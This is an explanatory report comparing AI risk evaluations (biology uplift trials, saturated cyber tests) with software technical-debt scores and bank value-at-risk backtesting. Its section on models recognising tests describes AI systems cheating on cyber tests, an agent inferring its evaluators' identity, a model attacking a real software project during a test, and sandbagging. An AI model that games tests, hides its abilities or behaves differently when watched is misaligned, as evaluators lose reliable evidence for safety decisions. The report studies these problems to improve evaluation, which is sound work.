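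In one study, researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, while the other could use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

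Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The other results weakly suggest a small benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but it fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

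The trial was too small to settle the matter because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

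This limits which thresholds a laboratory trial could enforce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a hypothetical later trial in which AI multiplied success by five. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could detect a fivefold effect, and theirs ruled one out for mid-2025 models. But detecting a doubling of an attacker's chances, which Anterola and colleagues give as an example of a biological floor, would require a much larger trial, and the leading models might change before it ended.

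### Better on a computer than at the bench

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave a similar generation of AI models to novices working entirely on computers. Some problems took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of the models.

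The two experiments measured different outcomes, so the 4.16 and 1.42 figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a written test predicts help with written work much better than help with physical work. A threshold based on o3's virology score would have marked a real change in what novices could do on paper but overstated the change in what they could do in the laboratory.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations and finds a simpler explanation for part of the result than a hands-on skill barrier that AI cannot lower. One task began with choosing the right materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the laboratory work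 look like the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones, and a few had used the wrong method. Only 29 people had tried something that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate for the physical part could be as high as 41%, though we can't know how the people who chose wrongly would have done with the right materials. The AI models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence that today's models are safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

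Automation could also reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues found in *ABC-Bench* (2026) that AI agents beat the median human expert on three computer-based biology tasks. In three experiments, they ran an AI model's instructions on a laboratory robot, which assembled the intended DNA. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

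### Newer trials and the choice of criterion

Later trials have tested whether AI helps people plan an attack, which is cheaper than watching them work in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large trial run for Amazon, with criteria defined in advance. People with a little relevant training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an AI model or an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had been written with AI.

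The outcome depended on the criterion. Under one criterion, the model's instructions had to be as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and some reached that level in all four fields. Under another, people with the model had to write materially better plans than people without it, and only the radiological plans met that standard. A company could therefore have placed the model above a threshold for "expert-level instructions" in four fields, but would have placed it above a threshold for "material uplift" in only one. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues want developers to specify the criterion, the participants and the comparison group before they see any results.

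A trial by Reflection, another AI developer, shows how little a small sample can establish. Novices had five hours to write a plan using either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, a competitor's model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The trial had few participants and one outlier. Reflection wrote that it could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A small trial normally can't support a conclusion that strong, because it is more likely than a large one to miss a real effect. Nobody checked the plans in a laboratory, although Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

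Researchers are trying to link written biology tests to real laboratory capability. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because tests that use tidy images from published papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary experiments. A $3.4 million grant, described in UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, will pay for research into how closely benchmark scores track real laboratory capability. Until someone measures that relationship, developers who set a cut-off score on a written biology test are guessing how much physical danger it represents.

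### When models outgrow a test

Even a valid test stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, a problem known as *saturation*. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench for this reason. The leading models solve about 93% of it, or 37 of 40 challenges, so a better model can solve at most three more, however much better it is. The 95% interval for 37 out of 40 runs from 80% to 98%, so the score is a poor measure of how far a model is above a threshold.

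Tests can also be too hard. Anterola and colleagues list four models that never completed The Last Ones in their tests, although their average progress ranged from 1.7 to 16 steps. Anyone who looked only at completed attacks would have seen no change until models began to finish.

Within months, AI models can improve beyond what a test can measure. AISI measures hacking ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 16 minutes. AISI had estimated that the figure for leading models doubled every 4.7 months, so going from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken almost two years. Within about eight months, however, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was.

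AISI deliberately limits models' performance in this test by allowing only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, models succeed too often for the calculation to be possible. The cap keeps new scores comparable with old ones, which helps track progress, but a capped score would be a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe.

A very high score on a saturated test still shows that a model has at least the ability the test measures, so the model has crossed any release threshold set below that level. Showing whether it has also crossed a higher threshold requires a harder test. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model pays no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI can't tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that future tests probably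 need human defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests are more expensive, and their results are harder to repeat because they depend partly on the defenders' skill.

### When models recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use, but test results can overstate or understate what a model can do. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that gets the answer without doing the task will appear more capable than it is. Under Anterola and colleagues' rule, one such run would be enough to trigger stronger safeguards. That mistake at least leads to more caution, but evaluators still need to check how each success came about.

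The opposite error may be more likely when a model recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI described an AI agent that worked out, from inside a closed test environment, which organisation was running it. The agent also inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together some of AISI's recent research, despite AISI's precautions. This shows that an agent can learn a lot about its evaluators, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

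AISI found more direct but ambiguous evidence when it investigated a July 2026 incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cyber test. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or better at noticing a test. A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2025, AISI evaluated ten methods for detecting it.

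A longer test does not solve this problem. Suppose a model answers 2% of restricted questions when it recognises a test and 10% when it doesn't, and it recognises nine test questions out of ten. Its expected score is 2.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%). On a test with 1,000 questions it would answer about 28, well below the 38 that a 1-in-20 rule allows at 95% confidence. Ordinary users, whose questions don't look like a test, would get answers at twice the permitted rate. Adding questions would only make the developer more confident in the 2.8% figure. To find the error, the developer would have to compare the score with the model's behaviour in real use, which the developer can observe only after giving somebody access.

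## Whether technical debt scores measure what they claim to

If a single number can capture something that nobody observes directly, technical debt should be one of the easier cases. A technical debt score is meant to represent the extra work that shortcuts in code will cause later, and programmers change most programs often enough to find out how much work that is. AI developers can compare a test for the worst harms with real use only if those harms occur, which they hope never happens.

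### From rule violations to a grade

SonarQube's debt ratio divides the estimated time to repair a program's rule violations by the assumed time to write the program. Each rule has a repair time in minutes, which SonarQube applies to every violation of that rule. Under the default settings in SonarSource's current documentation, the assumed writing time is 30 minutes a line, and a program needs a ratio of 5% or less to get an A, the top maintainability grade.

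For a program of 10,000 lines, the calculation is:

assumed cost of writing = 10,000 × 30 minutes = 300,000 minutes

largest debt for an A = 5% × 300,000 minutes = 15,000 minutes

The program can therefore need 250 hours of repairs, or about 31 working days, and still get an A. If a typical violation takes ten minutes to fix, that allows 1,500 violations, or one every six or seven lines. The allowance is large because it is based on an assumed writing time of 30 minutes a line, at which one person would need 625 working days to write the program.

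SonarQube's security and reliability grades depend instead on the most serious problem in the program, so a single *blocker*, the highest severity, produces an E however long the program is. Baldassarre, Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2020), in *On the diffuseness of technical debt items and accuracy of remediation time*, list all three grades for 21 open-source Java programs. They deliberately chose programs that fell short of an A on at least two grades, and all 21 fell short on reliability and security but got an A for maintainability. PDFBox, which handles PDF files, got an E for reliability with about one day of estimated repairs and an A for maintainability with 51 days.

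With the default settings, these programs have debt ratios from about 0.6% to 4.3%, so the A grade covers programs whose debt relative to size differs by a factor of about seven.

AI developers also have to choose between an average and a worst case. xAI's former limit of 1 in 20 worked like the maintainability grade, since one detailed answer about nerve agents counted no more than one vague answer. A rule based on the worst answer would catch the detailed one, but almost any model would fail it if tested for long enough.

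### A gate that stops a release

SonarQube's default quality gate sets four conditions for new code. According to SonarSource, the code must add no issues, someone must review every security-sensitive passage, automated tests must cover at least 80% of the code, and no more than 3% of it may be duplicated. Code that misses any one of these conditions fails the gate.

The debt ratio matters only if a team replaces the ban on new issues with a set of minimum grades, including an A for maintainability. A programmer who adds 200 lines can then add up to five hours of debt (5% of 200 × 30 minutes). SonarSource acknowledges that this option allows some new debt.

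SonarSource warns that strict conditions on old code can leave a project permanently unable to pass, which is a practical reason to judge only the new code. But debt can then accumulate even though every change passes. Suppose a 10,000-line program has a ratio of 1%, or 3,000 minutes of debt. If programmers add another 10,000 lines at 5%, the debt rises sixfold to 18,000 minutes and the overall ratio rises to 3%. Risk can accumulate in the same way when AI companies compare each new model with those already on the market.

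A quality gate also resembles an AI release threshold in that it can stop a release without anyone making a new decision, and the organisation that has to pass it usually chooses the conditions. Both use a number to represent problems that nobody can see on the day of release.

### Timing the repairs

The repair estimates are the easiest part of the score to check, because researchers can time people making the repairs. Saarimäki, Baldassarre and colleagues had 65 novice developers remove rule violations from 15 open-source Java projects (*On the Accuracy of SonarQube Technical Debt Remediation Time*, 2019). SonarQube's estimates were generally too high. They were most accurate for *code smells*, the maintainability problems that count towards technical debt, and least accurate for bugs.

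Baldassarre and colleagues extended the same study to 81 people and 21 projects, so the two results are not independent. The participants were final-year students in a software quality course at the University of Bari. They worked in teams of two to five, chose which violations to fix, and logged the time they spent understanding and changing the code. They fixed 3,636 of the 28,436 violations SonarQube found.

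Only 23% of the estimates were within 25% of the time taken, and 35% were within 50%. The median error was 67%, as when SonarQube predicts 15 minutes for a repair that takes five. On average, repairs took 30% less time than predicted according to the results table, though the text gives 26%. The printed formula divides each error by the actual time, but some reported averages exceed 1, which is possible only if the researchers divided by the estimate.

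A constant error of this kind would do little harm. If every repair took 30% less time than SonarQube predicts, SonarSource's example program with a ratio of 6.4% would have a true ratio of 4.5%. SonarSource could correct the grades by moving the 5% threshold to about 7%.

However, the error varied widely between projects. In jChecs, a chess program, 203 repairs took almost exactly the estimated time on average. In MovSim, a traffic simulator, 344 repairs took 64% less time than estimated. If both programs had a measured ratio of 5%, correcting for these errors would give 4.9% for jChecs and 1.8% for MovSim. Changing the threshold would not remove this difference. The error also grew with the size of the repair. Repairs estimated at up to ten minutes took 20% less time than predicted, while those estimated at 20 to 30 minutes took 56% less.

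The study may exaggerate how much SonarQube overestimates. Students who can choose their own repairs may pick easy ones, and they get faster when they fix the same thing repeatedly. In one project, 274 repairs were for the same rule. But experienced developers who know the code might be faster than students, and SonarQube does not specify whose time it is estimating. These experiments tested only the repair times, not the assumption that writing a line of code takes 30 minutes.

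### Whether tools agree on the worst files

A team has more reason to trust a technical debt tool if other tools identify the same files as the worst. Lefever, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools*, ran six tools on 14,795 files from ten Java projects and compared the 20 files that each measure ranked worst.

The tools disagreed even about the length of a file. For one file, three of them reported 5,991, 6,301 and 13,533 lines of code. Another tool counted only 7,631 lines of text in the whole file, so the highest figure cannot be right. Lefever and colleagues could not explain it.

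Long files tend to have more of every kind of problem, so tools can appear to agree just by flagging long files. To remove this effect, Lefever and colleagues divided each score by the file's length. Any two tools' lists of the 20 most complex files shared between 10.6 and 13.5 files on average before the adjustment, and between 1.0 and 2.9 after it. Two random lists of 20 from a project of average size would share about 0.3 files, so the tools agreed more than chance would predict, but not enough to help a team decide where to start.

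The adjusted figures are more relevant to a quality gate because SonarQube's debt ratio also divides by length. The adjustment may be too harsh on very short files, since a single problem can put one at the top of the list. But even without the adjustment, SonarQube and Designite, a tool that looks for design problems, had at least ten of their 20 worst files in common in only one of the ten projects.

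*Evaluating the Agreement among Technical Debt Measurement Tools*, by Amanatidis, Mittas and colleagues, found much better agreement. The study used SonarQube and two commercial tools, CAST and Squore, to rank the files in 25 Java and 25 JavaScript projects by technical debt. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical, averaged 0.78 for Java and 0.65 for JavaScript. These values make the agreement look stronger than it is, because three unrelated rankings would score about 0.33. The average correlations between pairs of tools were roughly 0.67 for Java and 0.47 for JavaScript.

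The two studies' results may differ partly because they used different tools. All three tools in the second study estimate the effort of repairing rule violations, whereas some in the first analyze how files depend on each other or how they have changed over time. Amanatidis and colleagues also ranked files by total debt without adjusting for length, so some of the agreement between tools may again be due to file length.

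All three tools did agree that a small set of files was high in debt. By one reasonable definition, this set contains about 7% of Java files and 4% of JavaScript files. The set shrinks as tools are added. In OpenNLP, a language-processing program, two tools agreed on 84 of 701 files, and all three agreed on 54. A team with limited time could sensibly look at those 54 first.

Amanatidis and colleagues propose using such files as a benchmark because the field has no *ground truth*, meaning no independent record of how much debt a file contains. Without one, researchers cannot be certain that any tool measures technical debt.

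Agreement between tools is a weak substitute for that record. The five OpenNLP files on which CAST and Squore agreed most closely are all stemmers, which reduce words in languages such as Turkish and French to their roots. Programmers normally generate these files with a compiler from a much shorter description and have little reason to edit them by hand, so a stemmer can break hundreds of rules while taking up almost no one's time.

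### Whether a high score predicts slow work

A manager deciding whether to delay a release also wants to know the interest on the debt, meaning the extra work the bad code will cause if it isn't fixed. SonarQube's ratio leaves this out. Even when its repair estimate is accurate, the code in question may rarely slow developers down.

Lefever and colleagues looked for signs of interest on the debt in each project's history, such as how often programmers had changed a file or fixed bugs in it. SonarQube's count of issues correlated at 0.5 or higher with the number of bug fixes in four of the ten projects, and with the number of changes in five. File length correlated that strongly with both in seven projects. After the adjustment for length, the correlation for SonarQube's count did not reach 0.5 in any project.

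The most successful measure counted files that repeatedly changed together although neither depended on the other in the code. It was still correlated with the number of changes in five projects after the adjustment, but it had an advantage because it uses the same history of changes that it was supposed to predict. Programmers may also change a file often because customers keep asking for new features, so the history is an imperfect measure of interest on the debt.

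Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus (2012), in *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, measured effort more directly. They hired six developers to carry out three maintenance tasks on four systems that did the same job but had different code, which makes it easier to attribute differences in effort to the code. They then compared the effort with several measures of maintainability, including two code smells and a widely used index. The measures were not consistent with each other. Only a system's size and *low cohesion*, meaning that its parts combine unrelated functions, were strongly associated with more effort.

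Four systems are too few to settle the question, because a useless measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them in exactly the right order. But Sjoberg and colleagues also warn that repairing the worst parts of a program may create more problems for the system as a whole, for instance if programmers split one large file into many that depend on each other. A gate could make this problem worse. The researchers recommend checking the whole system after local improvements.

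### Six components at one company

Paudel, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring the Impact of Technical Debt on Lead Time*, tested SonarQube's figures at a financial software company. For each of six components, they compared, month by month over two years, the debt per 1,000 lines of code with the average time tasks spent in development, review and testing.

If debt slows people down, tasks should take longer in months with more debt. The correlation between debt and task time was 0.55 in one component, and 0.28 and 0.01 in two others. In the remaining three it was negative, at −0.20, −0.34 and −0.41, so tasks tended to take less time when there was more debt. Each component had only 22 to 24 months of data, so correlations weaker than about 0.4 could easily be due to chance.

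The negative results don't prove that debt is harmless. Paudel and colleagues point out that developers may take shortcuts to finish faster, which would produce more debt and shorter times in the same month. The debt might slow work only later. Differences in the size and difficulty of tasks could also hide an effect.

The study also covers only a small part of SonarQube's scale. The components averaged between 57 and 269 minutes of debt per 1,000 lines, less than a fifth of the 1,500 that an A allows. The 21 programs that the Bari students repaired also had A grades, so neither study can show whether work becomes slower once a program crosses the 5% line.

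There is better evidence that very poor code slows development. Paudel and colleagues cite a study by Adam Tornhill and Markus Borg of 39 commercial programs, in which tasks took on average 124% longer in the worst category of code than in healthy code. Tornhill and Borg used a different quality score, so their result supports the general idea of technical debt more than SonarQube's way of measuring it.

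### Security warnings and trends over time

A debt score might still be a useful warning of other problems. In *On the capacity of Technical Debt to indicate security issues*, Apostolidis, Siavvas and colleagues analysed 414 popular Java projects containing 783,486 *classes*, the units into which Java code is divided. Projects with a larger share of high-debt classes tended to have lower security scores, though the correlation was weak. Classes more likely to have high debt also tended to have more security warnings.

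Both measures in this comparison came from automatic scans of the code, and a warning is not a confirmed flaw that an attacker could use. The comparison between classes used the total number of warnings, so class length could again explain much of the pattern. The debt figure came from a program that one of the study's authors had earlier helped to develop, not from SonarQube. Its developers trained it to recognise the classes that Amanatidis and colleagues' three tools all rated as high in debt, so it could repeat any mistake the tools shared.

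Improving a debt score may also do little for security. Apostolidis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people followed SonarQube's guidance to clean up code, then ran a separate security scanner. The two tools' findings overlapped somewhat, but the researchers concluded that fixing security problems takes more than general code improvements.

The debt ratio is more reliable when a team compares a program with its own past. If SonarQube consistently overestimates the repair effort for that program by 30%, a rise from 2% to 4% still means that the debt has doubled relative to the program's size, and the team can look for the cause. This comparison doesn't depend on the 5% threshold, but it requires the rules and the kind of code to stay the same. A new version of the tool with more rules can raise the ratio even if the code hasn't changed.

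Code written by AI could distort such comparisons more seriously. SonarSource offers a separate quality gate for projects in which AI agents write the code. An agent may take seconds to make a repair that SonarQube expects to take ten minutes, and it can also write far more lines than a person can. Suppose the 10,000-line program has 20,000 minutes of debt, which gives it a ratio of 6.7% and a B. If an agent adds 10,000 lines that break no rules, the ratio falls to 3.3% and the program gets an A, although nobody has repaired anything and there is now twice as much code to maintain.

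### What software teams can check and AI developers cannot

SonarQube's debt score and a typical AI capability test are both built from things that are easy to count, on the assumption that the total tracks a later harm or cost. SonarQube should give the same result whenever it scans the same code with the same settings, so it is more reliable than most AI tests. But the evidence above shows that this reliability does little to make the score valid.

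The comparison with file length could also be adapted to check AI tests. Lefever and colleagues found that most of the tools' elaborate measures were no better than length at identifying the files that programmers kept changing and fixing. The closest equivalent of length for an AI model is the amount of compute used to train it. If a capability test predicts harm no better than training compute does, a developer gains little by using the test for release decisions. However, this check requires a record of harm, and the two fields differ most in the records available.

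The students in Bari produced 3,636 comparisons between estimated and actual repair times in one university course. The company that Paudel and colleagues studied recorded more than 17,000 tasks in two years. AI developers have almost no outcome data like this for catastrophic harm. A developer who estimates that each release has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe would need about 3,000 releases without one to support that estimate with 95% confidence. At ten releases a year, this would take 300 years, and the models would be very different long before then.

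Mistakes also do much less harm in software. A team whose gate is too lax loses some working time, notices, and can tighten the gate the following month, but an AI developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

*Technical Debt Measurement*, a review by Moulla, Mnkandla and colleagues of 21 studies published between 2010 and 2023, lists the lack of real-world validation among the gaps in the research, even though there are plenty of outcomes to check scores against. For common harms such as phishing and fraud, AI developers could avoid the same gap by writing down before a release how much harm they expect at a given test score, then comparing the prediction with reported cases afterwards. This would be harder than timing software repairs, because victims don't always report crimes and investigators often can't tell whether a criminal used AI.

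Such a record would be weaker evidence about catastrophes. A test that predicts small frauds may fail to predict an attack on a power grid, which requires different skills and attracts different attackers. For catastrophes, developers can check only some of the steps between a test score and the harm, for example by measuring whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. They still have to assume how those steps relate to the final harm.

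## What statistics show about banks' reported risk numbers

Banks' trading desks produce the kind of record that AI developers lack. A bank's model estimates the value at risk (VaR) for the coming day, and by evening the bank knows how much it made or lost. *Backtesting* means comparing the two over many days. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on 1% of days, or 2.5 days in a 250-day trading year. Many more breaches than that suggest the model understates the risk.

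### Green, amber and red zones

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards that national regulators adopt. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank that uses its own model counts the breaches over the past year. Up to four breaches put it in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses, because regulators multiply the bank's own risk measure by a number that depends on how many breaches occurred. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five breaches, 1.92 at nine, and 2.00 at ten or more. Ten breaches raise the requirement by a third compared with the green zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model.

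Luck affects how many days a bank's losses exceed its value at risk (VaR), just as it affects an AI model's score on a short test. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the odds of each count for risk models of different quality. If a model covers only 97% of days, for example, losses exceed its VaR on an average of 3% of days instead of the intended 1%.

| Days the model really covers | Expected breaches a year | Green zone | Amber zone | Red zone |
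|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If regulators rejected every model with five or more breaches, they would reject about 11% of sound models each year and still accept 44% of models that cover only 98% of days. Over ten years, a sound model would have roughly a two in three chance of failing at least once. If regulators rejected only models with ten or more breaches, they would almost never reject a sound model, but they would accept 78% of models that cover only 97% of days. The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold for this reason. In its amber zone, where the count is ambiguous, a bank can present more information about its model before the supervisor acts.

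The multipliers are meant to correct the error that the breaches suggest. Five breaches in 250 days imply that the model covers 98% of days. If daily results followed a normal distribution, multiplying a 98% VaR by 1.13 would turn it into a 99% VaR, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to about 1.70 (1.50 × 1.13). Extreme losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution, so the correction may be too small.

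### Why regulators moved to expected shortfall

A loss that exceeds the VaR by a dollar and one that exceeds it by a billion both count as one breach. VaR itself also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. The Basel rules now base capital for trading risk on *expected shortfall*, which they calculate as the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days.

The trading desk in the earlier options example lost $15 million on 2% of days, so its expected shortfall was $12 million (2% × 15 ÷ 2.5%). After the desk rearranged its trades to lose $80 million on 0.5% of days, its expected shortfall rose to $16 million (0.5% × 80 ÷ 2.5%), although its 99% VaR fell to zero. When a portfolio's results are normally distributed, the two measures are almost equal, at about 2.3 standard deviations, so switching from VaR to expected shortfall matters mostly for portfolios with unusually large rare losses.

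Regulators set capital using an average of extreme losses, but they still backtest models mainly with VaR because it is much easier to check. Each day's loss either exceeds the VaR or doesn't. The average is harder to check because a year contains only about six such extreme days, and one enormous loss can dominate the result. A model could therefore pass even if it underestimates the losses on bad days, as long as it correctly predicts how often those days occur.

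### Six American banks during the Russian crisis

*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) was the first paper to directly compare banks' VaR figures with their trading results. It used confidential daily data from six large American banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000.

The banks' figures were usually too cautious. Over about 3,640 trading days across the six banks, sound models would have produced about 36 breaches, but the banks had only 16. At four of the six, the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on 1% of days.

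But 14 of the 16 breaches came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. One bank had only three breaches over the whole period, but those losses exceeded its VaR by an average of 5.8 standard deviations of its daily results. By the Basel count, that bank would have stayed in the green zone. The only bank with enough breaches to reach the amber zone exceeded its VaR by much smaller amounts.

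Berkowitz and O'Brien also tested a simple statistical model that used no information about what the banks owned. It forecast each bank's losses from the bank's past results, predicting larger swings after recent large ones. Its VaR was lower on average than the bank's own at five of the six banks, and losses exceeded it on about 1% of days, the intended rate. When markets became turbulent in August 1998, the model's VaR rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had breaches, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. The banks' figures moved less partly because regulation required them to use at least a year of market data, which prevented quick adjustments. The model had an advantage in the early months because its forecasts used data from the same period, and some of its breaches were clustered too.

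The banks overstated their risk for several reasons. Some added up the VaR of different desks as if all would have their worst day together. All left fee income out of their forecasts, although their trading results included it. Supervisors penalised banks only for too many breaches, so a bank that doubted its model could avoid a penalty by reporting a higher VaR. The overstated VaR was a safer basis for capital but less informative about the bank's actual risk.

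In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) found that banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates were highly conservative before the 2008 financial crisis, but that losses exceeded them too often, and in clusters, once the crisis began.

### Banks that are short of capital

Clustered breaches could be unintentional, the result of models that adjusted slowly to a change in the markets. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for signs that banks had a motive to under-report. A bank with little equity (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) has more to gain from reporting a low VaR, because raising new equity is expensive for it.

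Quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe provide 497 observations for 2002 to 2013. Sound models should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks' average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but they averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

The test distinguishes taking risk from misreporting it. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but its losses should still exceed that VaR only 1% of the time. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed effects that hit all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, which brought the total to about three times the usual number. The effect was nearly twice as large at banks whose share price had recently fallen by 5% or more.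 In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, it reached 4.35 extra breaches.

By the paper's rough estimate, a bank with that much less equity reported about 20% less risk than a truthful one. The average bank in the sample had to hold about $1.7 billion of capital against trading risk in 2008, so a 20% cut would have saved it around $330 million.

The Basel penalty does little to remove the temptation to underreport VaR. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports 80% of its true VaR will have breaches on about 3.1% of days, or nearly eight a year. Eight breaches raise the multiplier from 1.50 to 1.88. Since 0.8 × 1.88 is about 1.50, the bank then holds about the same capital as an honest bank. Until the breaches accumulate, it saves money by holding less, and it has about a 10% chance of staying in the green zone for the year. Extra scrutiny from supervisors is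 a further burden, but the capital penalty mostly just ends the saving. This fits Sizova's finding that actual penalties fail to deter misreporting.

Begley and colleagues also compared banks around the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank just inside the green zone has a stronger reason to avoid another breach than one that already expects to be in the amber zone. Banks with two or three breaches in the past three quarters averaged 0.50 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 2.48 for banks with four to seven.

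This comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on equity. Only 24 of the 445 observations were in the amber group. Breaches also tend to cluster, so a bank that has just had several may soon have more for reasons unrelated to incentives. Begley and colleagues' main result held when they controlled for past breaches, but they could not observe the choices inside each bank's model. They found that reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when equity was low, which suggests that banks used their freedom over the volatility assumptions to report less risk.

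### German banks' estimates before and after they counted

Loans offer a cleaner test because several banks often lend to the same firm. In 2007, new Basel rules allowed German banks to calculate the capital they needed for a loan from their own estimate of the borrower's probability of default. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years only some of a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement.

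*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this gradual introduction to test whether the estimates changed once capital depended on them. Its data are 2008 to 2012 records of loans of at least €1.5 million from the 45 German banks that adopted the new approach.

| Loans from the 45 banks | Estimated default rate | Actual default rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
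| Estimate determined capital | 1.8% | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Estimate did not yet determine capital | 2.6% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

Banks' risk estimates were slightly too pessimistic when they didn't affect capital requirements and much too optimistic when they did. The two groups of estimates might have covered different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower. Supervisors had approved the banks' better models first, so these estimates should have been more accurate than the others.

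Banks underestimated default risk most on the loans where doing so saved the most capital. In the Basel formula, a small reduction in an already low probability of default sharply reduces the capital requirement. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. On an unsecured loan of €100 in that group, a bank had to hold €1.90 of capital on average. At the actual default rate, it would have had to hold €6.10. Across all the loans, correct estimates would have raised the capital requirement by about €34.7 billion, or 76%.

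The banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing loans when the rules changed, a move supervisors could easily have noticed. But they underestimated defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose three banks estimate a firm's probability of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the truth is 2%. The most optimistic bank can offer the cheapest loan, so it wins the business and records 1%. Even if each model is right on average, the recorded estimates will be too low. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and it works like the regressional form of Goodhart's law described earlier.

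Behn and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated. A bank that believed these borrowers were safer would have had less reason to charge them more. However, the researchers had to infer interest rates from firms' accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. The banks held too little capital whether or not they underestimated the risk deliberately.

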